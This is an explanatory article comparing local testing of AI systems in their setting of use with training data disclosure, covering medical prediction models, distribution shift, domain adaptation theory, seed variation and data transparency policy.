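# Testing AI systems where they will be used, compared with disclosing their training data

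## Two kinds of evidence about an AI system

An organisation that wants to know whether an AI system will work can examine what went into the system, chiefly the data it learned from, or run the system on cases like those the organisation handles and count the mistakes. Buyers and regulators face this choice whether the system reads X-rays, ranks job applicants or answers customers' questions.

Suppose a software company offers a hospital an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. The alarm estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a threshold. The hospital could ask the company what data the alarm was trained on and how well it works on the hospital's own patients. The company could answer the first question today with a list of hospitals, years and patient numbers. Answering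 the second requires running the alarm on this hospital's records and comparing its output with what happened to the patients. The results can be disappointing. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* notes that one widely deployed sepsis model did substantially worse on external evaluation than during development.

Training data are the examples used to set a model's parameters, which are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Test data are examples kept out of training and used only to measure performance. To score a system on them, a tester also needs a reference label for each case, the answer that counts as correct, such as the diagnosis a panel of doctors later settled on. Training data disclosure is any release of information about the training data, from a short summary to full access.

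The intended use of an AI system is the purpose, users and population the developer says it is meant for, such as adults on general wards. The setting of use, or deployment environment, is the actual surroundings in which the system will run, such as a particular hospital's current patients, monitors, laboratory and nursing routines. The developer writes the intended use, but the setting depends on the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work. Two hospitals can both fall within the intended use and differ in almost everything else.

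### What a test measures

How informative a test result is depends on the measure used, and the common measures assess different aspects of performance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies them to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model's training data came from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test data came from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

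A surgeon needs a threshold to act on a probability. Experts often recommend 10% for ADNEX, so a patient whose estimated risk of malignancy is 10% or higher gets the more extensive operation. This threshold reflects a judgement that up to nine unnecessary extensive operations are acceptable for every malignant tumour that gets one. At this threshold, the model flagged 414 malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and correctly classified the other 296 as benign.

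| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the model flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| AUC | Chance that a random person with the condition gets a higher score than a random person without it | 0.91 |
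| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | 23% more malignant tumours than predicted |

AUC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and medical papers often call it the c-statistic. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. AUC measures only ranking, so calibration needs a separate check. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold. The probabilities that ADNEX gave these women add up to about 353 malignant tumours, whereas surgeons found 434. The model therefore ranked patients well but underestimated their risk overall.

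Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to mix up. Sensitivity starts from the patients who turn out to be ill, whom nobody can identify when the alarm sounds. Positive predictive value starts from the alarm, which is where the nurse starts too. It also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

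In the ADNEX test, nearly half the women had a malignant tumour. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a multicentre study that found malignancy in 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres and 10% at other centres. With those rates in the formula and sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the positive predictive value drops from 72% to 48% at the oncology centres and to 23% at the others, where about three in four flags would be false. Even the 23% is somewhat optimistic, because the models also ranked patients less accurately at those centres, with AUCs from 0.85 to 0.93, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 at the oncology centres.

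### Internal, external and local validation

Validation means testing a finished model, but the term covers tests whose cases come from very different sources. In internal validation, the cases come from the same population as the training data. Typically, the developer splits one dataset at random and holds part of it back for testing. External validation uses cases from a different place or period. Local validation uses data from the specific site that will use the model.

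Internal validation can greatly overstate a model's performance. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that learned to detect hip fractures from 17,587 radiographs. It reached an AUC of 0.78 on a randomly held-back share of the images. When the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics, such as age and body mass index, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched cases on hospital variables, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from clues about which patients get which scanner and how urgently they are scanned. A random split cannot reveal this because the same clues are present in both the training and test images.

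External validation is harder to pass. In a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUC was 0.76 on the development data and 0.64 on outside data. About a third of the drop does not count against the models, because it arose from the outside patients being more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank.

One external test also cannot establish how well a model will work at the next hospital. Researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. On average, deaths came to 65% of the number predicted, but the expected range for a new group was 23% to 189%. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model can be called "validated" once and for all, and they recommend a local validation study before a site uses one. They add that good results in tens of other locations would be reassuring but would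 not guarantee good results in a new one.

### Why performance changes from place to place

The general name for the cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard formal treatment. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs x and outcome y occurs. A shift is any difference between that distribution in training and in use, and it can arise in three main ways.

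In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(y|x), does not. Suppose a program learns from motorway journeys to estimate a van's fuel consumption from its speed, load and number of stops, and a city courier then installs it. Fuel consumption still depends on these inputs in the same way, but the program now has to deal with slow trips with many stops, which were rare in its training data.

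Alternatively, the prevalence can change, so that P(y) is different but P(x|y), what each kind of case looks like, stays the same. This is called prior probability shift or label shift. Suppose a spam filter moves from a public enquiries address, where half the mail is junk, to a private one, where one message in fifty is junk. The junk looks the same as before, but a far larger share of the mail in the junk folder will now be genuine, for the same reason that the positive predictive value fell in the ovarian example. Moreno-Torres and colleagues link this form of shift to problems in which the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, and covariate shift to problems in which the inputs determine the outcome.

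In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outputs, P(y|x), changes even though the inputs look the same. A program that learned to predict flat prices from size and street will misprice flats when a railway station opens nearby, because their prices change while their size and street do not. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, describes this as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since P(y|x) is what a model of this type tries to estimate.

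Real settings mix the three. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with outcomes in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%; by the end, it predicted 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. Patients had grown older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which would tend to raise the predictions, while better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had probably lowered the risk for a given patient. The AUC showed no steady decline, so anyone who watched only the AUC would have missed the growing error.

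Shift can also be present from the first day of use. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes drift over time from "setting drift", which appears as soon as a model is used somewhere unlike the place its data came from. The paper lists workflow, testing protocols and record-keeping habits among the causes.

A shift is a difference between two distributions, and training data disclosure describes one of them. A hospital that knows the age range and sepsis rate in the training data can compare them with its own, and may well spot a change in inputs or prevalence. It won't find concept shift this way, because concept shift can be detected only from local cases with known outcomes. Spotting a shift also gives the hospital reason to worry but doesn't show how much accuracy the system will lose.

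### Where the contrast comes from

Interest in training data as evidence owes much to several proposals from 2018. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) observed that every electronic component comes with a datasheet, while machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. They wrote questions for a dataset's creators to answer about its purpose, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include whether the sample is representative of a larger set, how this was checked, who collected the data and what they were paid. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), modeled on food labels, offered a standard overview of a dataset's "ingredients" for developers to consult before building a model.

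Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets partly because a model is unlikely to do well where its deployment context does not match its training or evaluation data. They also wrote that a datasheet is not meant to serve as proof of what a dataset contains.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) moved the emphasis from the data to the model. A model card is a one- to two-page document that gives the model's intended use and reports test results separately for different groups of people, recording instruments and environments. They wrote that the test data should represent typical use and also include harder cases. They were less strict about training data. The template has a section for it with the remark "May not be possible to provide in practice", and they asked for basic details where the full account is proprietary.

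Practice since then has been uneven. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), contrasts two of Meta's language models. LLaMA's model card gave the percentage of training data from each source, while LLaMA 2's mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. More recent proposals have turned to reporting tests. *EvalCards* (2025) faults datasheets for giving no consolidated account of a model's performance or the conditions under which it was evaluated, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes linking reporting templates to the logs of individual test runs.

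The other tradition is older and starts from trials. Gebru and colleagues themselves point to medicine, where reviewers look at a drug's chemical composition and the results of animal tests before they allow a trial in humans. Composition is part of the evidence, but it does not replace the trial. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, applies the same idea to software. It advises health organisations to test an AI system on their own representative data, and warns that a CE mark, the European sign of product conformity, does not necessarily mean the system will perform well with their patients, equipment or examination protocols. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, examines a related problem in national security work, which is how to evaluate a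 large system when one component learned its behaviour from data and is often a black box.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Under its item Measure 2.3, an organisation measures a system's performance or assurance criteria, in numbers or in words, documents the measures, and demonstrates the results "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)".

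The *Measure* chapter of NIST's companion Playbook turns this into tasks. Before deployment, organisations should measure the system in conditions similar to those they expect. They should count false positives and false negatives against correct answers from the deployment context, and record how the test setting differed from the real one. The reasoning is that tests on fixed datasets can only predict impacts from an approximation of expected use. NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. NIST's own experiments have gone beyond fixed datasets. In one pilot, evaluators combined model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and field testing (NIST, 2025).

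### A strong claim and a modest one

Someone persuaded by the testing tradition could draw a strong or a modest conclusion. The strong one is that testing in the setting of use makes training data disclosure unnecessary, so a hospital with good results on its own patients need not care where the model came from. The modest one is that even full disclosure cannot replace such testing, though it may be useful or even indispensable for other purposes. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) is close to the modest conclusion. It treats disclosures as valuable mainly insofar as they contribute to accountability, and critical evaluation as an essential tool for turning disclosure into accountability.

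The modest claim requires only that performance vary between settings in ways a description of the training data does not predict, which largely follows from the arithmetic of prevalence. The strong claim requires that a local test reveal everything a buyer might have learned from the training data, or at least everything that matters to the purchase.

An example in Mitchell and colleagues' paper gives the strong claim some support. They tested a commercial classifier of "toxic" comments whose training data were proprietary. By swapping identity terms into template sentences, they showed, without publishing the data, that the classifier's first version performed poorly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian". But some users had already reported the fault, so they had a good idea which words to try. They also concede that such sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

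Advocates of local testing still see a use for information about training. Helsedirektoratet makes the amount of clinical validation depend partly on how the developer trained the model and on the nature of the training data. NIST's Playbook, under Measure 2.3, suggests that organisations document whether the training data still represent the operational environment as conditions change. A deployer cannot do this without knowing something about those data.

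## What training data disclosure can and cannot show

The modest claim, that even full disclosure cannot replace testing in the setting of use, has a short mathematical basis. Call the finished model f, and let Q stand for the distribution of cases it will meet in use. Each case consists of an input x, such as a patient's record, and a correct answer y. A loss function L puts a cost on each output. The simplest one charges 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, though a hospital might charge more for a missed case of sepsis than for a false alarm. The expected error in use, also called the risk, is the average loss over Q:

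R_Q(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

The training data matter a great deal, but only because they helped to determine f, so they do not appear in this formula. Once training ends, the model's output for a patient depends on its parameters and the patient's record. Two models with identical parameters would make identical mistakes, even if they were trained on different data.

To estimate R_Q(f), a tester draws n cases from Q, runs the model on them and averages the losses. If the draws are independent and every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average, R̂, is far from the true value:

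P(|R̂ − R_Q(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 test cases, the chance that the estimate is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%, whatever data the model learned from. A tester with only 20 cases might reasonably let the training data influence the estimate, much as a doctor with an ambiguous scan considers the patient's history. That influence shrinks toward zero as the number of cases grows.

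Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee only for the distribution that the cases came from. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality does not hold when a sample from one setting is used to draw conclusions about another.

The tester also has to run the same f that the staff will use, including the software that runs the model. In an experiment in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), the same abdominal CT image got different predictions under Hugging Face and DeepSpeed, two software systems for running models.

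Sometimes nobody can get a fair sample from Q. For example, a hospital about to open its first stroke unit has no stroke patients to test on. Even where cases are plentiful, a test can miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. Q can also change after the test, so that this year's patients are a poor guide to next year's. Information about training could in principle help in all these situations.

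### Predicting error from the training data

Without a fair sample from Q, a buyer has to reason from some other setting, and the one that supplied the training data is an obvious candidate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how much worse a model can do when it moves. Their result covers models that give yes-or-no answers. It involves a source domain S, where correct answers are plentiful, a target domain T, where they are scarce or missing, and a class H of classifiers that the developer could have ended up with, such as every possible setting of a given neural network. For every classifier h in H,

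ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate in the target domain, which is R_Q(f) when the target is the setting of use. The term ε_S(h) is the error rate in the source domain. A summary of the training data contains no error rates, so somebody has to run the model on held-back source cases to measure ε_S(h).

The term d(S, T), which the paper calls the HΔH-divergence, measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that matter to classifiers in H. Two of these classifiers may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and the divergence is twice the largest such difference for any pair. A tester can approximate it without knowing any correct answers by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The value of d is about 0 if that classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it sorts the inputs perfectly.

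This procedure requires individual records from both domains. Summary statistics are not enough, because many different distributions share the same average age, proportion of women and sepsis rate. Even with the records, the bound is loose. Suppose a model errs on 5% of source cases, and the two hospitals' inputs are so similar that the best sorting classifier gets 40% from each hospital wrong. Then d is 0.4, and the bound allows a target error rate of 25% even if λ is zero. If the hospitals' scanners leave traces that make the sorting perfect, half of d is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

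Those figures ignore sampling error. With m unlabelled cases from each domain, the full theorem adds the term 4√[(2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) ÷ m], where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class H is, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For v = 1,000, which is small for a neural network, with 100,000 cases from each domain and 95% confidence, this term is almost 2, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem helps identify what the target error depends on, but it predicts that error poorly.

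That leaves λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H could achieve across both domains:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains. Concept shift can make λ large. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the target domain, and a hospital that had enough of those could count the model's mistakes instead. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ "nonestimable".

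More disclosure would not remove the difficulty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered a learner who has the labelled training sample and unlabelled inputs from the target, which is more than most buyers will get. They proved that assuming covariate shift, where only the inputs change, is not enough to guarantee success. The learner also needs the two sets of inputs to be similar and some classifier to work well in both domains. One popular remedy is to reweight the training sample until it resembles the target, but they showed that this can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical from the available data. The learner would need labelled cases from the target to know which task it faced.

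### Same data, different models

Even a complete copy of the training data omits the random seed, which also shapes the trained model. The seed is a number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it typically determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it processes the examples. A developer who trains twice on the same data with different seeds gets two different models.

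*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022, first posted in 2020), made this a prominent concern. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the training domain. In one example, models that read retinal images had the same training and similar test scores but performed differently on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. In another, similarly matched models that classify skin conditions performed differently across skin types.

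A speech recognition experiment suggests how much models trained on the same data can differ. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), researchers trained a model six times on the same 460 hours of speech, changing only the random seed. On held-back recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they spread over 8.57 points. The model with the best LibriSpeech score had the worst score on Common Voice, so a vendor who chose by LibriSpeech score would have picked the worst of the six for users who sound like the Common Voice speakers. All six started from the same parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training, though the researchers did not rule out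 small differences in hardware calculations. A datasheet describing the training data would be identical for all six models.

The effect may be milder in large language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-word predictions of differently seeded models differed throughout training. The predictions converged early on, then diverged sharply. They slowly converged again in larger models, but never did in smaller ones. Predictions were also less similar for rare words and words that carry content than for common words and grammatical ones such as "the". Hospitals and courts use many rare words, so predictions may vary more between models there.

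Variation between seeds also makes products harder to compare. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated such comparisons for medical imaging in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. In the earlier studies they drew on, scores had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.002 to 0.024, and they took 0.01 as typical. With that much variation, one method had to lead by more than about three percentage points before it was safe to claim it was better. A one-point lead was unreliable however large the test set. Their estimates come from datasets of a few hundred cases, and they expect the overall variation to shrink on larger ones.

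A hospital that tests one finished model mostly avoids this problem, because the seed's effect is already part of f. But the problem returns when the vendor retrains the model, because f can change while the description of the data stays exactly the same. The old test result then describes a model that the hospital no longer runs.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital is choosing between two vendors' software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and is worried about how well it will work for patients aged 80 and over. Each vendor trained its model on 100,000 X-rays. Vendor A's set includes 20,000 from patients in this age group, and vendor B's includes 5,000. A summary of the training data would make A look like the safer choice.

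The hospital then runs both models on its last 400 X-rays from patients over 80 with suspected pneumonia. Two radiologists have agreed on the correct diagnosis for each X-ray, and 100 of the patients had pneumonia.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Training X-rays from patients aged 80 and over | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Pneumonias found, out of 100 | 78 | 90 |
| False alarms among 300 patients without pneumonia | 60 | 45 |
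| Estimated error rate in this group | 20.5% | 13.75% |

This could happen in several ways. Vendor A might have taken its labels from billing codes, which are often wrong for old patients with several illnesses, while vendor B paid radiologists to read every image. Most of A's older patients might have been fit enough to stand in front of a fixed machine, while this hospital, like B's hospitals, X-rays many of its patients in bed with a portable one. B might also have given each X-ray from an older patient four times the normal weight in training, so that 5,000 images counted as much as 20,000.

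A fuller disclosure would have mentioned the billing codes and the portable machines, which would have made a careful buyer suspicious of A. But the buyer would still have had to guess whether better labels and more suitable equipment made up for having a quarter as many cases. The buyer could not have calculated an error rate from those facts, but could measure one directly by testing on the 400 X-rays.

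### Matching disclosures to goals

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. A developer can correct for a skewed dataset by giving more weight to examples from a minority, as vendor B did. A disclosure could mention corrections made while preparing the data, but no current transparency requirement covers those made in the design of the training algorithm.

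Their study, from Stanford University, concentrates on generative AI. It starts by separating five things that people mean by data transparency:

- **Level 1a, dataset information:** the size and sources of the data, how the developer processed them, and whether they include personal, copyrighted or synthetic material.
- **Level 1b, supply chain information:** who collected the data, when and how, along with consent, licences, contracts, vendors, and the pay of the people who labelled them.
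- **Level 2a, membership access:** an outsider submits a document and learns whether it is in the training data.
- **Level 2b, subset access:** an outsider can examine part of the data, or the prompts that generated synthetic data.
- **Level 2c, full access:** an outsider can examine all the data from one or more stages of development.

Shen and colleagues then ask what someone would need, at a minimum, to achieve each goal that supporters of transparency have, and how anyone could check that the disclosure was true.

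| Goal | Minimum disclosure | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data contain citizens' personal information | 1a and 1b | Regulators may need the dataset itself, or have to rely on complaints |
| Choose products that do not use personal data | 1a | Individuals have no comprehensive test |
| Find out whether one's own name or likeness is in the data | 2a | A user can see whether the model reveals it, but cannot rule out its use |
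| Confirm that the developer collected data from diverse sources | 1a and 1b | Regulators need a higher level of access |
| Confirm that the developer took steps to improve data quality | 1a and 1b | Regulators can inspect the processing code |
| Judge whether to trust predictions for someone with one's own profile | 1a and 1b | Users would need a higher level of access, such as a subset |
| Confirm that the data are representative | 2b or 2c | No method given |
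| Protect copyright | 2a | Checking the answers requires the training data |
| Confirm compliance with licences | 1b | Regulators may have to rely on data owners' complaints |
| Confirm compliance with other companies' terms of use | 1b | Those companies may be able to watermark their models' output |
| Confirm that training and test data do not overlap | 1a | The model's behaviour may expose large omissions |
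| Look for particular test examples in the training data | 2a | Results on benchmarks may give hints |
| Confirm fair pay, or the absence of forced and child labour | 1b | Consumers cannot check, and regulators may depend on complaints |

The row on representative data matters most to a buyer who hopes to predict performance. It calls for a large random sample of the data or all of it, whereas current laws mostly require descriptions. The row on trusting predictions for one's own profile seems to overstate what disclosure can show. A list of sources might give a patient reason to doubt a prediction, but the speech experiment shows that it could do little to justify trust.

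Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between goals and required disclosures the specification gap. One example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Google responded with brief general statements and Anthropic with a more detailed document, but the researchers judged none of them specific enough to guarantee the protection of personal data or copyright.

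They also describe a gap between what a law requires and what anyone verifies. Their example is the American food label, which inspired much of the talk about "nutrition facts" for AI. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped such sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained just two court injunctions for misleading labels. Training data are harder to check than vitamin content, because a model can be trained on a document without ever reproducing it, and can also reproduce a passage word for word that its training data never contained. Disclosure can also hurt honest developers, because admitting to the use of copyrighted or personal material may invite a lawsuit that costs more than the penalty for keeping quiet.

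Finally, even accurate disclosures may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Disclosure works only if readers understand the information, have an alternative to choose, and have enough influence for their choices to affect developers. American home buyers get about 50 disclosure forms, but these haven't stopped predatory lending. Someone who objects to models trained on most of the internet may find that every good model was trained that way. Companies can also respond in unhelpful ways. After sesame became a declared allergen in the United States, more foods listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty.

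The enforcement and impact gaps are probably narrower for a hospital than for the public, because a hospital can require disclosure by contract, hire someone to read it and buy from a competitor. The specification gap remains, because even a truthful disclosure that the hospital fully understands may not contain the information it needs.

### Questions that a local test leaves open

Training data disclosure can reveal problems that accuracy tests cannot. A model could perform very well on a hospital's patients even if it was trained on records that nobody had consented to share, or on books that the developer had no right to copy. Shen and colleagues stress that disclosure is only a first step, because the people affected also need a legal right to act on what they learn. If courts decide that training on copyrighted work is fair use, for example, authors will not be protected by knowing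 that their work was used.

Whether a test is valid can also depend on the training data. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test cases had no influence on f. Suppose a language model takes an exam of 1,000 questions, of which 300 were in its training data. If it gets all 300 right from memory and 60% of the others by its own ability, it scores 72%. It will score 60% for a buyer whose questions are all new.

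Fresh local cases usually avoid this problem, but a hospital that once shared its records with the vendor might test the model on patients whose records it was trained on. Being able to check whether a record was in the training data would help, although Shen and colleagues warn that membership in the training data is a fuzzy concept. A search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations of a test question, which can spoil the test just as much.

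Disclosure also helps find the cause of a failure. If a local test shows that the sepsis alarm misses many patients on dialysis, the hospital knows that it has a problem but not why. The training data may have left out such patients, in which case adding more data might fix the problem, or it may have included them with unreliable labels, in which case more of the same data would make the alarm worse. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, gives the example of Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which reproduced the gender bias in the company's past hiring decisions. A test on new applicants could have revealed the bias, but someone had to look at the hiring records to understand where it came from.

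Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the source of training data may be especially important when someone uses data or an algorithm for a new purpose. This is one situation where a fair sample from Q may not exist yet. For example, a developer who wants to adapt a hospital sepsis alarm for nursing homes would benefit from knowing whether the model relies on hourly blood tests, which nursing homes do not do. That information can rule out the idea before anyone spends money on a trial, but it can't show that the idea will work.

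Similar reasoning applies to rare events. Yoo describes AI weather models that beat conventional forecasts in early studies, including on the paths of tropical cyclones and on extreme heat and cold. Researchers still worried that the models had too few examples of rarer extremes to learn how different factors interact in them. A forecaster who knows which kinds of storm are missing from the training data can keep using a conventional model for those storms. Yoo adds that more data will not fix the problem if the new data have the same limits as the old.

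Yoo lists copyright, privacy and cybersecurity law as limits on how much training data a developer can release. Publishing medical records, for example, would harm the people that disclosure is supposed to protect.

### Warning that one patient is unlike the data

R_Q(f) is an average, but a patient has reason to care how often the model is wrong for patients like them. A model that is wrong for 5% of a hospital's patients might be wrong for half of those with an unusual anatomy, and a test that included only three of them would probably not reveal this.

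In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published by the Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2026) proposes a check called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before the device analyses a patient's image, separate software would compare it with the images used to develop the device. The software would produce a score from four measures: the image's similarity to the training set as a whole, the share of training images that closely resemble it, its similarity to the test set as a whole, and its similarity to its nearest match in the test set. If the image was an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the device, get its result checked, or give the result less weight.

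Coleman works with images because a dataset can be accurately described as diverse and still be uniform in the features that a neural network picks up. For example, a training set might include every age group and ethnicity, but all its images might come from one model of scanner. Coleman also doubts that doctors would read a description of the training data before each use, given how often they neglect drug labels. The manufacturer or a contractor would run the comparison on a secure system, so nobody would have to publish the images.

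So far this is only a proposal. Researchers would first have to establish how dissimilar an image must be to justify a warning, and Coleman states that a warning does not predict a failure. Like the divergence in Ben-David's bound, the method measures differences between inputs, not errors. It could flag an image because of a harmless metal clip, or give no warning about a normal-looking image from a patient whose disease the device always misses. Finding out whether the warnings are useful would itself require a test on local cases, to see whether flagged images have a higher error rate than the rest.

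### Disclosing test data

Proposals for "data transparency" often group training data with test data, but information about the test is much more useful to a deployer because test results measure f, while training data help explain how f came about. Ben-David's bound holds for every classifier in H, regardless of the data it was trained on. The source domain S can therefore be the population on which the vendor tested the model, in which case the vendor already has an estimate of ε_S(h).

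Coleman's similarity score would give more weight to test images than to training images, because the test images were used to check the device's performance. Only the manufacturer knows the details of the training process that determine how much a given training image affected the parameters.

Suppose vendor A had reported that its model missed 10% of pneumonias on images from fixed machines and 25% on images from portable ones. The hospital in the invented example could have used the figure for its own equipment, or averaged the two, weighted by how often it used each type. To do this, it would need to know who was in the test, which machines took the images, who decided the correct answers, and how the results break down by group. Such breakdowns are often missing. Coleman cites a study of 903 FDA-cleared AI medical devices, in which fewer than a third of the reported clinical evaluations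 gave results by sex and only a quarter covered age groups.

Yoo argues separately that developers should disclose how they test their systems, and gives an example from car safety. Seat belts that had passed a crash test failed when testers moved the test weight, which changed the angle of the pull on the anchors. The original pass was therefore not very informative without the position of the weight. Similarly, a report that an AI system "achieved 95% accuracy" is not very informative without a description of the test cases.

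A vendor should be slow to publish the test cases themselves. Once they are public, other developers can train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them along with other internet data, and the test loses the independence that made it worth running. Yoo makes the related point that the more people know about a measure, the easier it becomes to game. A vendor can avoid most of this problem by publishing a detailed description of the cases and the results for each group, while letting a buyer or an auditor inspect the cases in confidence.

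## Defining the setting and the claim to be tested

A hospital can't test whether a sepsis alarm works until it has decided what "works" means. The alarm might find most patients with sepsis but only after doctors have started treating them, or find them early but with so many false alarms that nurses start ignoring them. Before collecting any cases, the hospital needs to write down what it wants to show, for which patients, under what conditions and compared with what. Otherwise the people running the test will settle these questions as they go, often by measuring whatever is easiest to extract from the records.

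### Finding out what matters locally

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for the first part of this work, called context specification. It turns people's vague hopes and worries about a system into constructs, which are named and defined properties that an evaluation can try to measure. The paper's example is a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator that wants software to help it hire operations controllers, a job that affects safety. The operator has 1,000 employees, recruits across 20 regions and gets many applications. A vendor offers a tool that ranks applicants before interviews and includes a chatbot that recruiters can ask about each applicant.

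The operator starts by gathering information such as its hiring policies, the vendor's documents, any relevant logs and legal obligations, and a list of the people involved, from senior managers to applicants. It also considers how recruiters might use the tool in ways the vendor did not intend.

The next step is elicitation, which means finding out what these people care about through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. Documents describe the official procedure, but staff know about the shortcuts, incentives and time pressure. A language model can summarise the documents and suggest topics to discuss, but Holmes and colleagues think learning about informal practice usually requires talking to people.

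The operator then groups the answers into constructs. In the example, a question about whether the tool saves time or creates rework falls under "productivity", and a worry that employees will depend on it and lose their skills falls under "over-reliance". Others ask whether the tool shifts liability to frontline workers ("accountability"), and who benefits and who takes on new risks ("fairness and equity").

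Finally, the operator works out how the tool could affect each construct and what an observer would see if it did. Recruiters in a hurry might accept the top-ranked applicants by default, or the chatbot's summary might influence how they see an application before they read it. The tool might also rank people on criteria that have little to do with managing disruption on the railway. An evaluator could look at how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary or the application first, none of which would show up in a test of the model alone.

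Even a well-named construct can be hard to measure. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a six-stage evaluation framework that begins with context specification, uses the example of a school chatbot and describes over-reliance as teachers and students deferring their own decisions and judgements to it. But deferring does little harm on questions the chatbot gets right. Similarly, recruiters who rarely override the ranking may have stopped thinking, or the ranking may be good. To find out which, an evaluator would have to look at applicants the tool ranked wrongly and count how often recruiters noticed.

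The process produces a Context Brief, which records the people, workflow, decision points, constraints and open questions, and links each concern to a construct and possible indicators. Holmes and colleagues deliberately leave the final metrics to a later stage. Their sample brief also has no comparator and no pass mark. An evaluator using it would count overrides, but it doesn't specify how many would be a reason to reject the tool, or how well the recruiters chose controllers without it.

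### The evaluation contract

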